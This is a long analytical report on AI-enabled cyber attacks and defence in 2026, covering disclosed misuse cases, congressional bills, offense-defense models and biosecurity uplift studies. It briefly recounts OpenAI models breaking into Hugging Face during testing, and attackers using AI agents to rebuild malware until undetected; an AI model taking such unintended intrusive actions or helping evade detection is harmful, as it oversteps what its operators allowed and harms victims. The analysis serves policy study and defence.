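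On 27 August OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other organisations called for "a global surge in cyber defense" in an open letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. They warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). According to the trade site TechInformed, they asked governments to pay for defending essential services that lack staff or money and to give more defenders access to AI with hacking abilities. They also asked frontier AI companies for model access, funding and training.

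Most of this would be protective. But the signatories included many firms that sell cybersecurity products or AI models, and they proposed no limits on development. In *百余家科技巨头联名警告*, written for the Chinese business news service Yicai, 吕 (2026) noted that the letter set no timetable and made no investment commitment.

Two weeks later OpenAI did ask for limits. It wanted Congress to require testing, independent assessment, incident reports and evaluations that a model must pass before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). The company evidently saw restriction and build-up as compatible, since in one summer it paused some of its own training, signed a letter against banning open models, called for a surge in defence and asked for regulation.

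### The misuse cases disclosed in September

Ordinary misuse continued while policymakers in Washington argued about demonstrations and an accident. Anthropic's September report covers cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers included spies, criminals and amateurs.

One Russian-speaking operator, whom Anthropic connected with the espionage group Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The operator's AI agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malware and rebuilt it until it went undetected. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and threatens to publish it, took more than a terabyte from one technology provider. They also broke into a software company and stole data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

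The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes several other incidents. Two people whom Anthropic identified as undergraduates in China's Hunan province ran groups of AI agents against roughly fifty organisations. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a system for the state intelligence service that monitored about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, but the system kept working because it ran on other models on local computers. A group in Yemen used Claude to write rocket guidance software and test-fired a rocket, apparently without success.

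Anthropic found only one case of misuse involving its Fable or Mythos models. It was a case of distillation, which means training a rival model on another model's answers. In the other cases, attackers used weaker Claude models. Perhaps the safeguards on the strongest models worked, or perhaps attackers did not need those models. The export controls, the strictest government measure of the year, applied to models that hardly appear in Anthropic's own record of misuse. That record covers only Claude, and only the cases that Anthropic noticed and chose to publish.

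Distillation is the misuse most directly connected to a capability race, because it lets a competitor catch up. Anthropic accused seven Chinese AI laboratories of it and attributed more than 23 million exchanges with Claude between May and July to one of them, Moonshot. Anthropic's report came out around the same time as a US intelligence advisory that named six Chinese firms. Copying a product harms differently from stealing passenger records or guiding a rocket, but it gave officials a rival country to respond to.

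### Bills in Congress

The day after OpenAI's admission about the Hugging Face accident, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, unveiled the AI Kill Switch Act. It would apply to companies with at least $500 million in AI revenue, for models that took at least $100 million in computing to train. The companies would have to report safety incidents and build the means to slow down or shut off their systems, with fines of up to $20 million a day. The Department of Homeland Security could step in when a model took a dangerous action its developer had not intended, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026).

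The same week, six House members from both parties proposed independent security audits for the most powerful models. Senator Mark Warner wanted companies to submit such models to the NSA for testing before release. He had proposed this before OpenAI's disclosure and then cited the accident in its favour, as Kingdon would expect in a policy window.

Klonick objected that a kill switch addresses a machine that is too powerful, not a company that cuts corners, and that the government had already shown in June that export controls could have a similar effect. Rules that apply only to released models also would not have covered this accident, because it happened inside a company during testing.

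The pressure continued in September, when senators demanded information from OpenAI (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). On 16 September a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and Consumer Reports wrote to the Senate's leaders. They cited the summer's incidents and asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent evaluations and no weakening of state laws.

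By 4 December, members of Congress had made three major proposals, which the newsletter Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Sponsor | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| **FRONTIER Act** | Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
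| **MONITOR Act** | Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
| **SAFE AI Act** | A discussion draft with one Republican backer | Places government evaluators inside companies and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

More than a year after Anthropic disclosed the Chinese campaign and nearly five months after the Hugging Face intrusion, Congress had passed none of the strong bills that the incidents prompted, and there was still no federal statute on frontier AI. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start until 18 months after it became law.

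### What the incidents changed

The responses differed a good deal from one event to the next.

| Event | Kind | Main restriction | Main defensive build-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Espionage with Claude, disclosed November 2025** | Misuse | Anthropic banned the accounts | Better detection of attacks |
| **Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026** | Capability demonstration | Anthropic withheld the model, and released a safeguarded relative two months later | Project Glasswing and the defensive parts of the June order |
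| **Weakness in Fable 5's safeguards, June 2026** | Capability demonstration | Export controls for 18 days | A stronger classifier and joint research with the government |
| **Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026** | Accident | OpenAI paused some training | An open-source defence alliance and the August letter |
| **Cases disclosed in September 2026** | Misuse | Anthropic banned the accounts | Stronger safeguards |

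Nearly all the restrictions were short, and companies imposed most of them on themselves. The government's only compulsory restriction ended within three weeks. Anthropic's promise to give government testers early access outlasted it, as did the common knowledge that the Commerce Department could impose another.

The largest sum attached to any of these responses was also modest. Project Glasswing offered $100 million in credits, and that came from a company. The US government, by contrast, spent billions of dollars on biodefence after the anthrax letters. If AI incidents are speeding up a race, they do not seem to be doing so by attracting new public money for defence, unless the spending is secret.

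The dangerous capability did spread. About 50 organisations had Mythos Preview in April, and by June Anthropic was extending access to about 150 more. Defenders asked for this access, and the demonstration gave them good reason to. Insurance Journal reports that officials also pressed Anthropic to let more federal agencies use the model. But Anthropic had always intended to sell models of this class widely, so the alarm over Mythos may have delayed public access while speeding up access for defenders.

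Some of the responses, including OpenAI's pause and the June suspension, clearly would not have happened without the incidents. Officials were already working on the subject of the executive order, but Mythos made them move faster. The July bills built partly on older proposals. Nothing in the public record shows a company starting to train a stronger general model because of an attack.

Deliberate attacks produced the weakest government response, partly because the known cases did limited damage and many of the victims are still anonymous, which left little to alarm the public. The US government could also restrict an American company with a dangerous new model much more easily than a hacker in Russia. The case for staying ahead of China already had many supporters, and the attacks could still have strengthened it. Officials who already accepted that case would not have needed to announce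 a new policy, and this kind of influence is very hard to detect from outside.

### The pace of progress before and after

Frontier AI progress did not slow down overall. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, had scored 174, beating the previous record of 169 held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

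At the earlier rate, a five-point gain would take a little over four months. OpenAI was still calling Astra "upcoming" on 26 August, so this gain took less than eleven weeks. However, a single gap between two companies' releases is a noisy measure. Eight days after the new record, Epoch reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it.

METR, an independent evaluator, had access to Anthropic's internal data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimates that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. That earlier period ended just before Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign, so the estimate happens to compare roughly the periods before and after the incidents. The public cannot check much of it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative,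 saying that publishing it could help other developers speed up.

METR thinks that most of the speed-up in the race probably came from AI helping with the research, rather than from the incidents. Better models help researchers build still better models, and this would have happened even without the Hugging Face break-in.

Causation may also run in the other direction, with faster progress producing more incidents. Mythos alarmed people because it was so capable, and OpenAI's models could break into Hugging Face only because they had become very good at hacking. Progress and incidents would then increase together even if no incident ever changed a company's plans.

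In any case, much of what came out in the autumn was already under way when the incidents happened, because a frontier model takes months to develop and its data centres take longer. OpenAI began training the research models involved in the July accident in May and June. The companies also had other reasons to hurry. According to Bove, Anthropic and OpenAI were in a tight race in July to sell shares to the public. That gave each a strong reason to show off a better model than its rival's.

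The incidents may still have slowed progress. Suppose that without OpenAI's pause the best score in November would have been 177 instead of 174. The accident would then have delayed progress by more than two months at the old rate, and the graph would still have shown an acceleration. OpenAI stopped some of its most important training in the summer but had caught up with Anthropic by the middle of November, so any ground it lost to its main competitor was small or quickly recovered. However, Anthropic also had accidents that summer, which limits what this comparison can show.

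## Measurements of whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

Project Glasswing and the industry's August 2026 letter both relied on the idea that AI could help defenders more than attackers. Whether it does depends on the target, the defender's budget and the time frame.

Microsoft has large security teams and can send a fix to its customers overnight. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter et al., 2025) cites an average of 471 days for hospitals to install a fix. A ransomware gang can choose the weakest hospital, while a spy who wants one ministry's files must get past that ministry's defences. The same AI model could therefore make hospitals less safe and ministries safer.

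Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, points out that the balance can be measured in money spent, damage done, a country's power to threaten others, or inconvenience to users, such as having to remember many passwords. Even spending is hard to compare, because estimates of what an attack costs differ by a factor of up to a million.

Lohn collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace and nine that defenders do. For example, attackers need only one success and can choose when to strike, but defenders design their own networks and can watch what happens on them. Lohn added 48 claims about cyber conflict from a list that Jervis helped compile, and considered how each might change as AI improved. This produced 44 expected effects, some good for attackers and some for defenders. AI could watch a network more closely than tired analysts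 do, but the AI systems a company installs are also new targets for attackers. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre where Lohn works, concludes that there is no single answer to whether AI helps attackers or defenders more.

### How more effort can help attackers first

When AI makes flaws easier to find, it has much the same effect as attackers and defenders both hiring more people to look for them. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that adding searchers on both sides tends to help attackers at first and defenders later.

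Suppose a program has 10 undiscovered flaws, and an attacker and a defender each find some of them at random. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws the defender missed. The table shows the average results when both sides find the same number of flaws.

| Flaws each side finds | Only the attacker finds | Both find | Only the defender finds | Neither finds |
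|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 2.1 | 4.9 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

When the attacker and defender each find few of the flaws, they seldom find the same ones, so the attacker can use nearly all of those it finds. When both find most of the flaws, the defender has already fixed most of the ones the attacker finds. If both find equal numbers, the attacker can use the most flaws when each side finds half. In general, if there are *N* flaws and the attacker finds *A* and the defender *D*, the attacker can use *A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N* of them on average.

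The formula also shows why a head start is valuable. If the defender gets a better tool first and finds nine flaws while the attacker still finds one, the attacker can use only 0.1 flaws on average. If the attacker later gets the same tool and also finds nine, the average rises to 0.9, but it never reaches the 2.5 it would have reached if both sides had improved together. Staged access could work this way if the diffusion lag is long enough for defenders to find and fix most of the flaws.

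Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that the flaws attackers find are unrelated to the flaws defenders find, and that nobody adds new ones. If both sides use similar AI tools, they may find the same flaws, which would help defenders. Guo and colleagues suggest that randomness in AI models' answers could instead lead them to different flaws. New software also brings new flaws, so defenders have to find them faster than programmers add them. Garfinkel and Dafoe considered the short-run effect of automation ambiguous, and thought defenders would clearly gain only if they could find a large majority of the flaws in their systems.

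The model leaves out the work of installing fixes. If fixes reach only 60% of computers, the attacker can still use an average of four flaws per computer after both sides have found all 10. If fixes reach fewer than half of computers, more searching by both sides helps the attacker at every level of effort, so the second stage, in which defenders gain, never happens.

### What experts expect

Most expert assessments predict an early advantage for attackers. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a rapid consultation of experts, reasons that AI can easily compress an attacker's work, such as finding a flaw, writing an exploit and composing a convincing email, into fewer, faster steps. Defenders' work is harder to speed up because they have to check alerts, coordinate several teams and change systems that other people depend on. The experts thought that limits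 on access to leading models might give defenders time but would not last, because the abilities would spread through openly available models.

*Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, found that AI had so far helped defenders on balance, by letting them monitor more systems and respond to attacks as they happened. But it gave three reasons why this might change. The best results increasingly require running a model for a long time, which costs money. AI might carry out whole attacks at a speed that people cannot match. And AI makes mistakes, which matter less to a criminal than to a hospital whose automatic defences might shut down the wrong machine.

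Invented figures can illustrate the cost argument. If a thorough search of one program costs $10,000, an organisation with 1,000 programs would need $10 million to search them all, while an attacker could spend $10,000 on the most promising one. The example exaggerates the problem for widely used software, because the company that makes a program can search it once for all its customers. It applies better to programs that an organisation wrote for itself or that nobody maintains any more.

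Guo and colleagues reviewed how far people had used AI at each step of attack and defence. In 2025 criminals were already using AI on a large scale to deceive people, but the researchers found no work on using it to install fixes. They expected attackers to benefit first, because many defensive tools also help attackers and fixes take so long to install. They thought defenders could eventually gain the advantage through a coordinated effort. They based this forecast on argument and published test results, not on measured rates of successful attack.

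*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), published by the Institute for Security and Technology in September 2026, reports a survey of more than 100 national security practitioners. Cybersecurity Dive reports that 57% thought AI was helping attackers more than defenders in the near term. More than eight in ten also thought it would "very likely" improve every kind of cyber defence they were asked about. These two views are compatible if attackers improve faster than defenders. According to the foreword, respondents considered speed of response the biggest gap in defences against AI threats.

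These assessments rely on many of the same arguments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. A more direct method is to have AI systems compete against each other. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes 23 contests in which AI agents attacked their opponents while defending identical systems. The agents patched a flaw in 54.3% of cases and broke into the opponent's system in 28.3%. The success rate for defence fell to 23.9% when the patched system also had to keep working, and to 15.2% when the agents also had to keep every intruder out. Neither of these lower rates differed significantly from the success rate for attacks. The contests were small and used models from 2025, but they show that whether attackers or defenders come out ahead can depend heavily on what counts as a successful defence.

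### The case for defenders in the long run

Several people who expect attackers to gain first also expect defenders to catch up. The National Academies' experts describe a future in which AI continuously searches a network for flaws, fixes them and looks for intruders. Defenders can see far more of their own systems than outsiders can, so they would have an advantage that attackers could not easily copy. AI could also eliminate whole classes of flaw by helping programmers rewrite old programs in languages that prevent common memory errors, or prove mathematically that a program behaves as intended. Both used to take too much expert labour for most software.

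There is some evidence that AI can patch flaws as well as find them. In a contest run by DARPA, AI systems found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code, and patched 61%, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). But planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, and the contestants did not have to get organisations such as hospitals to restart their machines to install the patches. According to the same report, defenders in some cases now have only days to deal with a flaw after its disclosure. If an organisation needs 471 days to do so, having AI write the patch in an hour instead of a week makes almost no difference.

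Whether AI helps defenders more in the long run therefore depends mostly on whether it can speed up the testing and installation of fixes as much as it has sped up the discovery of flaws. CSET likewise expects defenders to gain more than attackers if AI does this work reliably and the work keeps up with the faster discovery of flaws, but considers this far from guaranteed. Large software companies could reach that point years before small businesses do.

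### Flaws found, fixed and exploited in 2026

By mid-November 2026, researchers and software makers had recorded more than 100,000 security flaws that year, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, as Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). The count covers only published flaws, so it can rise because people search harder or because there is more flawed software. AI probably contributes to both, since programs written with AI assistants can contain new flaws.

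VulnCheck also found that the share of flaws that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%, so twice as many flaws means twice as many exploited flaws. On these figures, attackers would have exploited about 1,400 of the flaws recorded in 2026, compared with fewer than 700 of those from 2025. The estimate is rough, because attackers have had little time to use the newest flaws and some attacks go undetected. It also counts flaws rather than victims, so the flaw behind EternalBlue would count once, however many computers WannaCry infected.

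Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (October 2026). This shows that a rich company can write fixes very quickly, but the count doesn't measure how many customers installed them or how many of the flaws an attacker would ever have found. Customers who wait to install the patches may be worse off, because attackers can study them.

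Maintainers of free, open-source software, who are often volunteers, have had more trouble keeping up. Anthropic publishes a ledger of flaws that AI has found. A critical review by VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger and another 4,866 whose maintainers had received a report, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026). So only about 4% of these flaws were marked as fixed. Maintainers may have fixed some flaws before anyone updated the ledger, and some reports may concern trivial problems.

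An unfixed flaw does little harm as long as nobody else finds it. RAND estimated in 2017 that outsiders rediscover about 6% of secret flaws each year. At that rate, a long queue of flaws waiting to be fixed would be fairly safe. But people did most of the searching then, and attackers with AI tools may now find the same flaws much sooner.

Claude Mythos Preview was clearly better than earlier models at attacking test systems. The UK AI Security Institute found that it solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises and completed a simulated 32-step takeover of a company's network in three of ten attempts. Nobody was defending the test networks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence and found that the ability to exploit flaws had really jumped, to about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.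 Defenders most need the ability to find flaws. Exploits matter more to attackers, although defenders also use them to prove that a flaw is serious.

### What early access to Mythos changed

Later data suggest that the model did help the companies that had it find more flaws. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared 13 firms in Project Glasswing with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude, for six months on either side of the April launch. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to the Chinese firms, each publishing about 36 more flaws a month on top of an earlier average of 29. Disclosures of high-impact flaws increased even more. The number that a typical firm credited to its own staff rose from about 4 a month to 32.

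Chinese firms are an imperfect comparison, because they are smaller and disclose flaws under different rules. Compared with 26 large non-Chinese firms, the Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by only about 40%, and the result was statistically weak. But Mosk had to end that comparison in May, because some of the other firms may have gained access to Mythos in June.

The firms also fixed flaws reported by outsiders as quickly as before. Developers of Linux, the open-source operating system, usually passed on fixes for the Glasswing firms' flaws within a day. However, these measures include only flaws that somebody had already fixed or disclosed. Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about a month, most of them still undisclosed. Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms, so a large backlog of undisclosed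 flaws may be building up.

Mosk then found that, relative to the Chinese firms, the share of the Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two-thirds. It had started at 1.4%, coincidentally the same as VulnCheck's figure for all software. But both before and after the launch, attackers exploited about 6.5 of each month's disclosures within three months. If the firms publish 380 flaws in a month, that is 1.7%. If they publish two-thirds more, or about 630, it is 1.0%, even though attackers exploit just as many flaws.

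The firms were therefore mostly finding flaws that attackers were not yet using. This still helps if attackers would have found them later, but Mosk's data end too early to show whether they would have. Before the firms got Mythos, attackers had already developed many of the exploits they used in the summer. The data are also too noisy to rule out a moderate rise or fall in attacks, though they rule out a doubling. Mosk calls the fall in the exploited share suggestive rather than established.

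Independent researchers, who earn rewards by reporting flaws, had to compete with the Glasswing firms' new tool, Mythos. Those who had worked only on those firms' software reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software. Some of the decline may have begun before the launch. If the rest was a response to Mythos, the model indirectly helped companies that did not have it. But measured against the large firms outside China, the number of the Glasswing firms' flaws with public exploit code grew about as fast as disclosures did. People who had not installed the fixes therefore faced more ready-made exploits, even if few attackers had used them yet.

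Mosk could see when companies released fixes but not when users installed them. The study also covers a period when some of the world's richest software companies had a model that attackers did not. The study is good evidence that a head start can help such companies find flaws, but much weaker evidence about small organisations or periods when both sides have equally good models.

### Why biology is different

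The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. A software company can search its own code for flaws and send every customer a patch, but nobody can fix weaknesses in the human body this way.

An AI agent can carry out a cyber attack by itself, but making a biological weapon still takes skilled laboratory work. Researchers have therefore tested how much AI helps people without training, and the results depend heavily on whether the task is on paper. In a small trial that Anthropic published in May 2025, people drafting plans to acquire a biological weapon scored an average of 63% with Claude Opus 4 and 25% with only the internet. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as novices without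 them on biology tasks done at a computer.

By contrast, AI gave novices no clear advantage in laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), 153 novices spent up to eight weeks on harmless tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Because so few people finished, the trial could have missed a substantial benefit. The models were also more than a year old by December 2026, and the trial does not show how much AI would help people with laboratory training.

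Defenders' main difficulty is time. Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID virus in January 2020, and Moderna and its government partners settled on a vaccine design within days. Regulators in the United States and Britain authorised the first vaccines that December, after large trials. By the end of 2021, about half the world's population had received a full initial course, but fewer than one in ten people in the poorest countries had received a dose. AI could help most with the design stage, which was already the fastest. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, wants vaccines to be ready for authorisation within 100 days of a virus being identified. People would still have to make and deliver billions of doses while the disease spread.

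No equally good figure exists for the attacker's side. In work that became public in 2017, a Canadian team rebuilt horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, in about six months, but they were experts copying a known virus. In 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the roughly 300 designs they tested worked. Designing a virus that spreads among people would be much harder to do and test, so neither case shows how long an attacker would need. But an attacker can work in secret for months or years, while the defender's response begins only when doctors notice the disease.

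Garfinkel and Dafoe's hopeful second stage, in which defenders eventually win because a program contains a limited number of flaws, is also less likely in biology. There are far more possible pathogens, and defenders could not develop, test and stockpile a vaccine against each one. They would do better with protection against many diseases at once, such as good masks, cleaner indoor air and drugs that act on whole families of viruses. AI might help design these, but factories and builders would still have to produce and install them.

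One part of biological defence does resemble software. Companies that sell synthetic DNA use computer programs to check orders for dangerous sequences. In October 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported in Science that AI could redesign known toxins so that some of these programs missed them. Before publishing, the researchers had warned the screening companies and helped them write a patch. The improved programs caught about 97% of the redesigned sequences most likely to work. Like any software patch, this one works only where it is installed, so it does not help at DNA companies that don't screen their orders.

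## The argument for building frontier AI faster in order to defend

In November 2025, Anthropic revealed that hackers had used Claude to spy on companies and governments. It justified its decision to "continue to develop and release" models that people could misuse in this way by arguing that the abilities that helped the hackers also make Claude crucial for defence. The company's investigators had used Claude to analyse the enormous amount of data from the case.

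That is a reason to keep developing AI and to let defenders use it. It does not show that anyone should develop AI faster, because a hospital that wants Claude to watch for intruders can use a model that already exists. To justify going faster, someone has to argue that defenders need the next model before attackers get a similar one, and that hurrying would give defenders more time.

In April 2026 Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, came close to making this argument in the Financial Times' *China’s own Mythos is coming*. He wanted the United States to maximise its lead over China because a defender with the better model can patch flaws before an adversary exploits them. Defenders would have to repeat the patching with each new model. The lead was estimated at about seven months. In June David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, used a similar estimate to argue against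 strict regulation. Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* quotes him as saying that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts".

Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) goes further, citing the espionage campaign and the Hugging Face intrusion as evidence that the United States must speed up AI for both attack and defence and achieve "cyber overmatch". Booz Allen is a contractor that sells cyber services to the US government, and its report openly calls for a capability build-up in response to a misuse incident and an accident.

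Slowing a rival can also lengthen a lead, and it gives defenders more time without bringing the next dangerous model closer. In *2028* (2026), Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. Like McGuire, it would get there mainly by stopping Chinese companies from obtaining American chips and copying American models.

The case for building frontier AI faster depends on six claims:

- Attackers will get comparable models whatever the leading developers do.
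- Defenders gain more from these models than attackers.
- Defenders need frontier models, and cheaper or more specialised tools are not enough.
- They can turn a lead into working protection before attackers catch up.
- When the leader speeds up, its followers do not speed up as much.
- The extra risks of haste are smaller than the gain in protection.

### Whether attackers will catch up anyway

In mid-2026, most estimates of the American lead were short. *After Mythos*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, put China seven to eight months behind. Around the end of April, Sacks predicted that within about six months all frontier models, including Chinese ones, would match the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview, according to Lokmat Times' *AI is changing cyber offense and defense* (2026). Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that in July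 the Chinese model Kimi K3 beat leading American models on several benchmarks. These results make a lead of several years hard to believe, though they do not prove equal skill at hacking.

Attackers will probably get models comparable to the leaders' eventually, but when they do depends partly on what governments do. McGuire argues that Chinese models would trail by years without American and allied technology, and complained in April that Chinese companies could freely rent restricted chips through the cloud. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026), a US rule now requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November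 2026) say the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses cloud access to such chips entirely.

Having a model is also different from using it well. Anthropic claims that a government could put a new AI capability into military use "in weeks, not years". Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies Chinese AI, disputes this in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He studied more than ten technologies with many uses, including electricity, and found that economies and armies took decades to absorb them.

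This argument applies better to armies than to hackers. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign combined Claude with ordinary hacking tools and did not have to reorganise a military, but hospitals and water companies must change how they work before AI can protect them. If Ding is right about how slowly large organisations change, defenders may fall behind attackers.

### Who gains, and from which models

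Most experts who have assessed the question expect AI to help attackers first. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026) gives some reasons to doubt this. Saxe argues that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check their software before they release it. A skilled team of attackers can already break into almost any organisation, so better tools add little to its chances. Defenders are losing, so they have a strong motive to adopt anything that helps. Lohn also cites defenders' greater numbers, and adds that attackers have to avoid escalation and work without legitimacy.

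But AI may help unskilled attackers much more than skilled ones. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Chris Meserole (2026) told Congress that small water, energy and health organisations may not have been worth a skilled attacker's effort in the past. Automation reduces the effort needed to attack them. Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI, also argued that defenders should get new capabilities first.

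If attackers' advantage is temporary, getting through that period faster might reduce the total damage. The National Academies describe the challenge of the next several years as speeding up the move to a period when defence scales better. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, more searching for flaws helps attackers at first and defenders later, so better models could get both sides past the worst point sooner.

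That happens only if people install the fixes. In August 2026 Michael Duffy, the acting chief information security officer of the US government, told a conference that the backlog of flaws awaiting repair was larger than ever, according to E&E News' *Cyber experts warn AI is overwhelming their response to system flaws*. A better model would find flaws faster and could make the backlog even larger.

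Frontier models seem to help with the hardest searches for security bugs. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers, who had access to Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025. They presumably also worked harder on security that month, so the model may not account for the whole increase.

Cheaper models can do much of the other work. In their August letter, OpenAI and its co-signatories advised organisations to use "capable, lower-cost models for broad coverage" and save frontier models for the hardest problems. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman describes asking a model already on sale to check a personal website. In about 15 minutes it found 13 problems, mostly wrong settings or outdated software, and it fixed them over the next hour. A hospital could not let an AI system change its settings so freely, but it has many of the same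 problems.

Saxe lists the weaknesses that let attackers into most networks, such as exposed administrator pages, old software and accounts with too many privileges. Nobody needs a frontier model to find these. But companies that make browsers and operating systems have a good reason to want the best model early, because an attacker with a frontier model may find flaws in their products that an older model would miss. This is a much stronger argument for giving the model to a few dozen software makers first than for speeding up the whole industry.

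### How long a lead has to be

Suppose defenders use a new model to find a set of hidden flaws on the day they get it, and attackers get an equally good model seven months later. An organisation that needs four months to fix the flaws finishes three months before the attackers get their model, while one that needs twelve months is exposed for five months. These repair times are invented, but Guo and colleagues cite an even longer average for hospitals, 471 days.

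| | Lag before attackers catch up | Repairs take 4 months | Repairs take 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Current pace** | 7 months | 3 months to spare | Exposed for 5 months |
| **Leader gets the model 2 months sooner, attackers do not** | 9 months | 5 months to spare | Exposed for 3 months |
| **Lead grows to 18 months** | 18 months | 14 months to spare | 6 months to spare |
| **Both sides develop twice as fast** | 3.5 months | Exposed for half a month | Exposed for 8.5 months |
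| **Both sides develop half as fast** | 14 months | 10 months to spare | 2 months to spare |

A longer lead helps only organisations that would otherwise install the fixes too late. The 18 months that McGuire hopes for would be enough for the slower organisation, but the faster one would have been safe anyway. An organisation that never installs the fixes remains exposed however long the lead is.

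If both sides develop twice as fast, attackers still trail by the same amount of progress, but they cover it in half the time. Repairs take as long as before, so both organisations have less time to spare before attackers catch up, and they have to start new repairs more often. If a new model used to appear every six months and now appears every three, the slower organisation would on average be exposed to the flaws from nearly three models at once, up from less than one.

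AI could also shorten repairs. If both sides developed twice as fast, the slower organisation would be better off than before if its repair time fell by more than half, from twelve months to less than six. The case for speed is strongest if this happens. But even with a better model, a hospital would still have to test a fix and find a time to restart its machines. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the best results for AI-enabled monitoring and repair still came from controlled or pilot settings. It also cites a warning that more than 10% of AI-written code contains new flaws, which would add to the repairs.

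Aspen Digital's *Beyond model restrictions* recounts that in June the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, urged executives to act within months. If the slower organisation cut its repair time from twelve months to four, it would benefit as much as it would from eight extra months of lead, without helping attackers.

The example also assumes that attackers have to wait for a rival's model. The hackers of 2025 used Claude, so they didn't have to wait. A thief could also copy the leader's model, as somebody stole the NSA exploit behind WannaCry. The length of a head start therefore depends as much on safeguards and good security as on the skill of Chinese engineers.

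### Distillation and the speed of followers

The table has the leader speeding up by two months while attackers continue at their old pace. In practice, followers may speed up too. Suppose the leader finishes a model *a* months sooner, and for each of those months its follower finishes *s* months sooner. The lag in the example becomes:

7 + *a*(1 − *s*)

When *a* is 2, the lag grows to nine months if *s* is 0 and to eight if *s* is 0.5. It stays at seven if *s* is 1. If *s* is 1.5, because the leader's progress has alarmed its rival into a much bigger effort, the lag shrinks to six months.

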